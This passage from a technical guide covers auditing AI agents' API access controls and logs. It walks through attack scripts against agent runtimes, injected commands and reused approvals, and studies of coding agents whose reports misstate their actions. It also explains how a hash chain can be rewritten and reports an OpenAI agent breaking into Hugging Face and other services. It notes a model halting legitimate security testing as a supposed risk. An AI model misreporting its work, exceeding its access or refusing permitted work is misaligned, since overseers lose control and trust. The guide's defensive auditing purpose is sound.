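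Other sequences begin with a harmless-looking request. In one of Kaur's cases, a single query to a US Department of Defense system returned 2,000 identifiers of other users' files. A separate download function accepted those identifiers without checking who owned the files. Five of the 84 flaws appeared only when a record was in a particular state. At Shopify, for example, staff could still open the details of a customer who had been removed from their company. The tester should therefore repeat the ownership tests after archiving an invoice or moving an employee to another department.

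Suppose A's rate limit is 100 requests a minute in total, across all its tokens. The tester sends 60 requests with each of two tokens within one minute. The last 20 should fail. If all 120 succeed, the service is counting requests by token. In another run, the tester renews a token halfway through to see whether the count restarts. Only 19% of the test suites in KushoAI's data test rate limits, partly because ordinary test software gives poor control over timing. Setting the limit to five requests a minute in a test environment makes the test easier.

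### Why the test caller should assume the worst

All these tests use a script that sends the forbidden request every time, as if an attacker had complete control of the model. Testing with a well-behaved agent could fail to reveal a missing check, because the agent would almost never send the request. If the model declines to request invoice 1042, the tester can't tell whether the service would have refused it.

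In 141 of 144 sessions in Liu's experiments, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol model received text designed to lead it into an attack but never attempted it. Those sessions therefore don't show whether the access controls would have stopped the attack.

A script also takes few resources to run and is repeatable, so an auditor can run the same test before and after a repair. But it covers only the requests someone thought of. Live agents can help find others, which the tester then adds to the script.

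### A benchmark of agent runtimes

Liu's study, posted in June 2026 and revised in November, compares ways of controlling an agent's tool calls in runtimes (the software that executes those calls) modeled on MCP. A script attempted 18 attacks, such as using another person's data or reusing an approval that had already served its purpose. It also ran 25 legitimate tasks.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks prevented | Inconclusive | Legitimate tasks completed |
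|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Connection controls, all prompts approved | 11 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| Connection controls, all prompts declined | 3 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| HCP, Liu's own runtime | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 |
| Checks in a gateway and the service | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 |

The connection controls included ownership checks, approval prompts and scans for suspicious text. Declining every prompt stopped more attacks but also blocked 11 of the 25 legitimate tasks. When every prompt was approved, only one legitimate task failed. The owner of a note had authorized another caller to read it, but that configuration checked only who owned the note and refused the request. A tester who tried only forbidden requests would have missed this wrongful refusal.

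Liu wrote the attacks and both runtimes that scored perfectly, so the scores show that the runtimes enforce the rules Liu had in mind. Their agreement is more informative because one runtime keeps its checks in a central program and the other divides them between a gateway and the service. This suggests that having the checks matters more than where they run, provided that every call passes through them.

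Liu also removed 16 mechanisms from copies of HCP, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Without the check that matches each call to a grant, six more attacks succeeded. But seven of the removals let no additional attack through. One was the removal of the audit log, which isn't supposed to stop attacks. Tests written specifically for the other six mechanisms showed that they did matter. The 18 attacks hadn't exercised them, or another check had stopped the attack first.

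Auditors can disable the ownership check in a disposable copy of the invoicing service and rerun the test suite. If every test still passes, the suite doesn't test ownership.

#### Live models and real servers

In the experiments with live models, deepseek-v4-pro reached the attacker's goal four times when nothing restricted it, once by transferring money to the attacker. With either set of checks in place, it never reached that goal. The checks blocked all ten calls it made toward attackers' goals.

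One limit of the experiments was that some models never attempted the attack. Liu also found that narrow permissions interfere with legitimate work. The permissions came from one correct solution to each task, so the checks refused some calls that used a different date or title. In a follow-up with three other models and no attacks, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without the checks and about 88% with them. Liu later reviewed 241 refused changes and judged that 219 differed substantially from the correct solution used to set the permissions, though that doesn't prove a user would have objected to them.

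On real MCP servers, the checks stopped a write to a forbidden file but did not stop the agent from reading a secret and sending it to a permitted destination as ordinary text. A rule that blocked outside messages after any sensitive read stopped this leak but also refused an unrelated, harmless note. Handles worked better. A handle is a reference that lets the agent pass on data without reading it, and the runtime can check the destination. But handles can't protect a secret that the agent already knows, and every configuration leaked mislabeled data. An auditor should therefore test whether the agent can read sensitive data and then send it, and repeat the test with the data's label missing.

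### What automated testers can find

Software can easily generate and send 720 requests, but working out which ones the service should refuse is much harder. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) explain why in *ABSENTIA*, using an invoicing service of their own. Its code returns any invoice to any logged-in user who supplies the number. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct if the company treats invoices as shared documents. No general rule can distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in what the company intends.

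Duarte and colleagues tested several tools on the source code of web applications with 30 known access-control flaws. CodeQL and Semgrep, which scan code for patterns, found none. An AI agent that searched freely found 3. ABSENTIA found 19. It used the same model but directed it to examine every endpoint in turn, infer what that endpoint should guarantee and look for a request that would violate that guarantee.

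Along with those 19 flaws, ABSENTIA reported many false leads. It produced an average of 77 reports per application, and a second model confirmed about half of them. A human reviewer confirmed 42% of a sample. On eight of the smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only half of the flaws appeared in all five runs, so a clean report from one run is weak evidence that an application has no flaws. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet-5, found 22 of the 27 flaws whose endpoints ABSENTIA had located, compared with 19 for the original model.

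AI testers can also mistake an ineffective permission check for a working one. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that the model they used found nothing wrong with such a check in a business-intelligence platform. Any user who learned the identifier of another user's access token could delete that token, because the code checked whether callers could delete a token of their own and then deleted whichever token the request named.

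The FLINT system lets a model suggest which checks protect each record, but a separate program must confirm in the code that the check concerns that record. FLINT detected 85.2% of 69 known flaws, while the same model working alone detected 46.7%. It also found 112 previously unknown flaws in open-source applications. Both FLINT and ABSENTIA need the source code, which A won't have if it buys its invoicing service from a supplier.

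AI agents that attack a running application also struggle to work out who is meant to have access. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), agents made 1,584 attempts to find known flaws in business logic, and 1,353 failed. The most common reason, in 34.59% of the failures, was that the agent didn't work out who should be denied which operation on which record. Agents can also mistake intended access for a flaw. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports more than 200 suspected flaws that agents found in about 25 web applications, along with many false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent showed that one user could read another's data but missed that the two were meant to share it.

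A company can reduce both errors by giving the tool its table of expected answers and letting it try many variations, which automated testers do well. In KushoAI's data, AI had written the cross-user tests in 71% of the suites that contained any, while people with knowledge of the business had written almost all the tests for abuse of business rules. KushoAI sells AI-written tests, so it has an interest in these figures, but this division of work between AI and people is plausible.

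AI agents that run these tests can mix up accounts or stop early. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the agents worked with named sessions such as `user_a`, `user_b` and `admin`, because unguided agents lost track of whose login they were using. A tester that confuses two accounts may report a leak when a user was reading her own record. In the same study, GPT-5.4 repeatedly stopped because it classified the testing itself as a cyber risk. If a model stops partway, the report should list the remaining tests as not run.

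### Testing on live systems

Testing with a request that the service should refuse is risky because, if the control is missing, the service will carry it out. If the tester tries to delete B's real invoice and the ownership check doesn't work, the test will reveal the flaw but also delete the invoice.

Most of the 720 tests should therefore run on a separate copy of the service with invented data. Barach recommends invented data and also describes scheduled tests in a pre-production environment that includes the gateways. To confirm that the copy is separate, the tester should first check that no credential in the test environment works on the live system. At PocketOS, a credential in the test environment also worked on the live system.

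A copy can still differ from the live service in its settings, keys or code version, so a smaller set of tests should run in production. These tests use two fictitious companies, A and B, and the tester swaps record numbers only between them. Deletions and payments involve only records that A can lose without harm, and payments are for trivial amounts and go to an account that A controls. Rate-limit tests should have their own request allowance, or they may block real customers.

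*ATOBench* (2026) instructs an AI tester to take similar precautions, such as comparing each result with a normal request, preferring proof that only reads data, and collecting minimal evidence. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard for an AI tester, as they are for any agent, so a tester that can choose its own requests should run in the copy of the system. In production, a script can replay reviewed requests.

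The system's owner must agree to the tests, in writing if the owner is another company, because reading someone else's records without permission may be a crime even when the purpose is good. The agreement should state which accounts and addresses the tester may use, when the tests will run, and who can stop them. If a test exposes a real customer's record, the tester should stop at the first one and keep only what they need to reproduce the problem. AuthProbe, for instance, saves the identifiers and status codes but not the record's contents.

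Afterwards, the tester deletes the fictitious companies and revokes every token created for the tests. A forgotten test account can cause a breach. In 2025, two researchers got into the hiring platform McHire through a dormant test account whose username and password were both 123456. The platform didn't check who owned each record, so they could then retrieve other applicants' records by changing a number. This flaw potentially exposed up to 64 million records.

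## What counts as evidence that the controls worked

Suppose company A runs its 720 tests on September 30, and the invoicing service gives the expected answer every time. A's audit criteria cover every payment since July 1. If an engineer switched off the ownership check for two weeks in August, the tests would not reveal it.

### Design and operation

Financial auditors separately assess whether a control would meet its objective if it ran as intended and whether it did run that way. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees the auditors of public companies, calls the first design effectiveness and the second operating effectiveness.

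Source code and a written rule are evidence of how a control was designed, while a test on the live service is evidence of how it operated on the day of the test. To cover the rest of the quarter, the auditor needs records of the requests the service received and of any changes to its code and settings.

The standard ranks four ways of testing a control, from the one that ordinarily produces the least evidence to the one that produces the most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. For the ownership check, performing the control again could mean applying the rule to each request recorded in August and comparing the results with the service's original decisions.

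The standard also treats automated controls as generally less risky than manual ones if the controls over the computer systems work. The auditor can therefore test the ownership check once, then use deployment records to show that nobody changed the relevant code or settings between July 1 and September 30. This shows that the check stayed the same, but not that every payment went through it.

### Who wrote the record

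Evidence about an agent's actions can come from five sources. For the question of whether the agent paid invoice 1041, they rank roughly in this order:

| Source | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving system's log | Which request arrived, with which token, and what the service did | Who was behind a shared account, and why the agent acted |
| A gateway's log | That a request passed through, when, and where it went | Requests that took another route |
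| The identity provider's log | Which tokens it issued, to whom and with what scope, and who approved them | What anyone did with a token |
| The agent software's trace | Which calls the model proposed and what it had read before | Whether the trace is complete and true |
| The model's explanation | That the model produced those words | Whether they are true |

The best source of evidence depends on the question. If A wants to know whether Maria approved the payment, the identity provider's log is best. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes such a log, which shows when an agent asked for approval and whether the user approved, refused or let the request expire. But only the trace is likely to show that the agent had just read a malicious email.

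*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it without detection. The agent's own account gets the lowest grade. Logs that the agent's provider controls come next, because the provider can alter them but the agent can't. Records that an outside party has witnessed rank above those logs, and records from computing environments that can prove which code produced them rank higher still.

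#### The agent software's trace

The trace is useful, but the software being audited writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Traces can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model proposes three at once, the software rejects them all and prompts it to send only one. The saved record omits this exchange. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had replies missing for this or a similar reason, though each record read as if it were complete.

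#### The model's explanation

Agents' summaries leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their tool calls, using a collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. If that also holds for payments, an agent's explanation is least reliable when the agent did something unexpected, which is when an auditor most needs it.

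Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding sessions, and 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found were inaccurate reports, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe good work, so success at the task doesn't show that the report is accurate.

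A structured self-report from the model isn't a second source of evidence. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested one that the model wrote along with its answer, and found that it repeated what the answer said. A second model may be a poor judge too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare agents' claims with the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the human reader accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusions about how often the reports were false.

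An auditor can still use the agent's explanation as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes "I paid invoice 1041 after Maria approved it", the auditor can check the payment against the service's log and the approval against the identity provider's log.

### What one record has to contain

Here is a poor log entry for the payment of invoice 1041:

```
2026-09-14 11:45   svc-agents   payment   OK
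```

It shows that some agent paid something. A sufficient entry might look like this:

```
{
  "event":     "pay-58213",
  "time":      "2026-09-14T11:45:07.312Z",
  "parent":    "run-7719/call-4",
  "user":      "maria",
  "agent":     "payables-agent",
  "grant":     "g-2204",
  "operation": "pay_invoice",
  "object":    "invoice 1041",
  "arguments": { "amount": "2000.00", "account": "S-17" },
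  "decision":  "allow",
  "policy":    "payments, version 12",
  "result":    "paid, transaction 90331"
}
```

Each field answers a question that the auditor would otherwise have to leave open:

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| User and agent | Did Maria make the payment, or did software acting for her? |
| Grant | Had she given the agent this authority? |
| Operation, object and arguments | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
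| Decision and policy version | Did the service apply the rule in force at the time? |
| Result | Did the payment go through after the service allowed it? |
| Time | Had anyone withdrawn the permission by then? |
| Parent | Which earlier call or agent led to this one? |

The policy version is easy to overlook. Suppose A raised its payment limit from $5,000 to $10,000 on August 15. An $8,000 payment on August 3 looks correct under today's policy, but it broke the $5,000 limit in force that day. The parent field matters because harm often comes from a series of calls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore treats the sequence, not the single action, as the unit an audit system has to preserve.

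Refused requests need the same fields, plus the reason for the refusal.

Draft standards don't yet require all of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing one based on *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. A log could meet that minimum without showing how much the agent paid or to which account.

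A companion proposal, IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), would tie each authorization to the exact bytes of the request and pair it with a record of what the agent's side sent. An auditor could then detect that someone had changed an amount from $2,000 to $9,000 between approval and sending.

### Secrets and personal data in logs

The more a log contains, the more someone can learn or steal from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to record inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. An investigator would want all of that, but the log would also copy much of A's correspondence with suppliers to a place where other people can read it.

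Bearer tokens should never be in a log, so the entry above identifies the grant by number. The log doesn't need the supplier's full bank account number either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, the HMAC codes described earlier for macaroons. Any longer text that reviewers need goes in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The hashes need a key because account numbers are short, and without one someone could hash every possible number until one matched.

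A keyed hash lets an auditor who has the key check whether two payments went to the same account, or whether the account is on A's list. The amount has to stay readable, because the auditor can't use a hash to check that it was under $10,000. The audit criteria can guide these choices. A field that no criterion uses and no investigator is likely to need is a good candidate for removal.

### What a hash chain can show

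NIST's design tenets call for logs that reveal tampering. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record's hash covers that record and the previous record's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Each hash below is the remainder after dividing by 997:

```
hash = (7 × previous hash + amount) mod 997, starting from 1

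payment 1    $2,000    7 ×   1 + 2,000 = 2,007   →    13
payment 2    $4,000    7 ×  13 + 4,000 = 4,091   →   103
payment 3    $3,500    7 × 103 + 3,500 = 4,221   →   233
```

Suppose someone changes payment 2 to $400. Its hash should now be 491, but the log still has 103. If they also correct that hash, payment 3's hash should be 955, but the log still has 233. Deleting payment 2 also breaks the chain, because payment 3's hash should then be 600. A real system hashes the whole record with a function such as SHA-256. Finding a different record with the same hash is easy in this toy version but infeasible with SHA-256.

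Someone who controls the whole log can defeat the hash chain by changing payment 2 and recomputing every hash from there on, which produces a consistent chain of 13, 491 and 955. An auditor can detect this only if someone else kept a copy of the old final hash, 233. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

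The other weakness, that the software may never log a payment, has no such remedy. If it never logs payment 2, it computes the hash of payment 3 directly from payment 1. The resulting chain, 13 and 600, passes every check. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the software assigns a number only when it writes a record.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify even when the record it covers is incomplete or false. They added one to a coding agent's software, then made the software leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

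### Comparing independent logs

To find events that one log omits, an auditor has to compare it with a log that someone else writes. For September, the totals might be:

| Record | Payments by A's agent |
|---|---|
| Agent software's trace | 4,180 |
| Gateway's log | 4,180 |
| Invoicing service's log | 4,183 |
| A's bank statement | 4,183 |

Three payments reached the service without passing through the gateway. Perhaps the agent found another token and called the API directly, or another program was using the agent's account. Such differences can also have innocent causes. A payment requested just before midnight on September 30 may reach the service in October, and software may log one payment twice when it retries a request.

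The auditor should match individual records in the agent's log and the bank statement by their identifiers, because the totals can agree even if the log omits one payment and includes a false one for the same amount. Tracing from the statement to the log shows whether the log omits payments, while tracing from the log to the statement shows whether the logged payments happened.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works. They fixed the comparison rules before the test and kept a separate log of everything that passed between the agent software and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps in 15 of them.

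Readers who had only the agent software's record did much worse on an earlier set of 115 alterations. One AI model noticed 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records, while another noticed 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Panels of three people noticed 37%. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may differ for other work.

A second log can contain the same false information as the first if it only records what the agent software sends. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues made the software change a failed test result to a pass before the model or the record received it. The log of the model's traffic then contained the false result, but the log of programs had the true outcome because it recorded whether the test program itself had reported failure. For payments, the equivalent record is the bank statement.

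#### When a record is missing

Zhao judges a claim about an agent to be supported, contradicted or undecidable. In an invented case, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this testable, Zhao limits the claim to emails with attachments sent in one month, and requires the authorization server to have recorded an approval for each recipient and attachment before the agent sent the email.

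For one email, the agent's log shows that the user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail gateway shows the delivery, but the authorization server's complete log contains no approval. The agent's own software wrote the confirmation, so it doesn't count as an approval, and the email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour has been lost. The approval may have existed, so the auditor should report the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, and report the lost log as a separate failure.

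A single violation contradicts the claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no email went unrecorded. Zhao proves, for a simple model of record-keeping, that no reliable rule can return "supported" if the firm could have left a forbidden email out of its own log without changing any independent record, however good the log looks.

### Samples and whole populations

Suppose a company's agents make a million API calls in a quarter, and 10 of them break a rule. An auditor examines 60 calls chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

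```
1 − (1 − 10/1,000,000)^60 ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%
```

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 violations among a million calls, an auditor would have to examine about 259,000 of them. A sample of 60 makes more sense for work done by people. If there were 10 violations among 1,000 payments, an auditor who checked 60 would have about a 46% chance of finding at least one. If all 60 were clean, the violation rate could still be as high as 4.9%, by the calculation used earlier for 300 clean runs. That may be tolerable for a manual procedure with 1,000 payments, but among a million calls it would mean up to 49,000 violations.

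The remedy is to test every record by query. This one looks for payments that broke A's first criterion, under which the invoice must belong to the company of the employee the agent was acting for:

```
SELECT p.event
FROM payments p
LEFT JOIN invoices i ON i.number = p.invoice
LEFT JOIN users u    ON u.name = p.user
WHERE p.time >= '2026-07-01' AND p.time < '2026-10-01'
  AND p.agent IS NOT NULL
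  AND (i.owner <> u.company
       OR i.owner IS NULL OR u.company IS NULL)
```

The last line catches payments with missing information. Without it, a payment with no recorded user would not appear in the results, because in SQL a comparison with a missing value is never true. The condition on the agent field still has this weakness. If the agent used Maria's own credential, the field is empty and the query skips the payment.

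The auditor should therefore compare the number of payments the query examined with the number on the bank statement. The auditor should also add a few invented violations to a copy of the data to confirm that the query finds them. If invoices can change owner, the query must use the owner at the time of payment.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it covers, and what it leaves out and why. They cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 responses were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, which is where the tool stopped reading. The hashes of those responses were correct but might have covered only the beginning of each page. An export that silently stops at 100,000 rows would mislead A's auditor in the same way.

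Sampling is still useful for checks that an auditor can't do with a query. An auditor can read 30 approvals in full to see whether the summary on Maria's screen described each payment accurately, or phone a few suppliers to confirm that the goods arrived. If the aim is to find problems, the sample doesn't have to be random, and the auditor can focus on payments just under the limit and first payments to new accounts. But an auditor can't estimate the overall violation rate from a sample chosen that way.

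### Records for long-running agents

On Monday, Maria tells her agent not to pay the packaging supplier until she has settled a dispute with it. By Thursday the conversation is too long for the model, so the software replaces the older part with a summary that omits her instruction. The agent pays the supplier. The payment log shows a valid token, a known account and a permitted amount, but nothing that explains the mistake.

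Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose recording more than tool calls. Their software writes a record whenever information moves between the model's working text, its stored memory and the outside world. This includes reading a document, summarizing a conversation, saving or merging memories, calling a tool, handing work to another agent and undoing a step. Each record contains:

- the time, the step and the hash of the previous record
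- who acted, on whose authority, under which approval, and how many times the agent has already used that approval
- hashes of the information before and after, with labels for how trustworthy and how sensitive it is
- the checks that the software ran and the instructions that still apply
- for actions and undone steps, which saved states the record refers to

Counting uses catches an error that checking tokens alone can miss. If the software undoes a step and repeats it, a single approval can lead to two payments, each with a new, valid token.

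The records were tested on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, including dropped instructions, reused approvals and commands hidden in documents.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard traces (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
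| New records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Fixed checks, which are ordinary code, missed cases where a summary had lost an instruction through rewording. Detecting these usually takes a model. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields linking each piece of information to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

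The gap between the new records and the older ones is partly due to the test's design. Shah and Kathrotia designed the new records around the kinds of fault they then introduced, while a log of tool calls was never meant to show what a summary had left out. The results show that the new fields contain the information needed to detect these faults, but not how often they would catch faults in a working business.

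The fixed checks are fast. Most took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, and the check on summaries took 81.6. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte, plus storage for any full text.

Shah and Kathrotia assume that the agent software is honest and that nobody can rewrite the store. Since that software writes all these records, they are better for explaining a payment than for proving that no other payments happened. To prove that, A would still need the service's log and the bank statement.

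### How long to keep records

If A's auditor starts work on November 1 and the service deletes its logs after 90 days, the logs from July are already gone, even though A's criteria cover the quarter that began on July 1.

Incidents can take as long to surface. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27 and that a team had noticed some of the same behavior about a month earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until July 20. By then the earliest signs were nearly eight weeks old, and a 30-day log would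 no longer have included them. Ten days later, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the agent had also entered accounts at four other services.

Retention should therefore cover the audit period, a realistic delay before anyone discovers a problem, and the time to investigate it. For A, that is closer to a year than to 90 days. Shah and Kathrotia add that if an agent saves something to its long-term memory, the conversation it came from must be kept for as long as the memory. Otherwise nobody can trace a bad decision to its source.

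Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with the duty to delete personal data, but a hash chain can allow both. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a hash of each message, while the message itself is stored in a separate encrypted column. When the retention period ends, the software erases the message and adds a record of the erasure. The chain can still be verified, and the decision remains in the log.

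Records are also useless to an auditor who can't get them. In a September letter from his office (2026), US Rep. Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested about several incidents. The contract with the supplier should settle the auditor's access to the service's log.

### Gaps in vendors' audit logs

Even a log from a large, independent vendor can be incomplete. In November 2025, OpenAI reorganized the software behind its API platform and left out one setting. The audit log then stopped recording certain events, including the creation of API keys and service accounts and the removal of users. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events and learned of the problem from customers on February 19, 2026. It could reconstruct some of the entries, but the record of who performed each action is permanently lost, so an auditor who found a key created through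 one of those unrecorded events could not learn from the log who had created it.

Two of Microsoft's products had similar gaps. The security company Datadog set up an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and performed actions that the log should have recorded, according to Microsoft's documentation. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of action left no entry, including removing an agent's login requirement and switching off the recording of its conversations. Microsoft fixed all four gaps, but logging for two of the actions later became unreliable again, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

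The other gap was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files. The log normally showed which file Copilot had read, but it showed no access if a user asked for a summary without a link to the file, according to *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* by Pistachio, a security training company. Pistachio found this by accident in July 2025. Microsoft fixed it in August and told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that reports described no specific harm from the flaw, though missing entries would also make harm hard to find.

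Datadog's method works for any log. The tester performs each important action from a test account, waits for the log to update, and looks for the entry. A single check in October 2025, before an audit, would not have revealed OpenAI's gap. A could instead have its agent pay a one-cent test invoice every morning and have a program check all four records for the payment. If the August 12 payment is in the bank statement but not in the service's log, A knows to within a day when the log began to fail.
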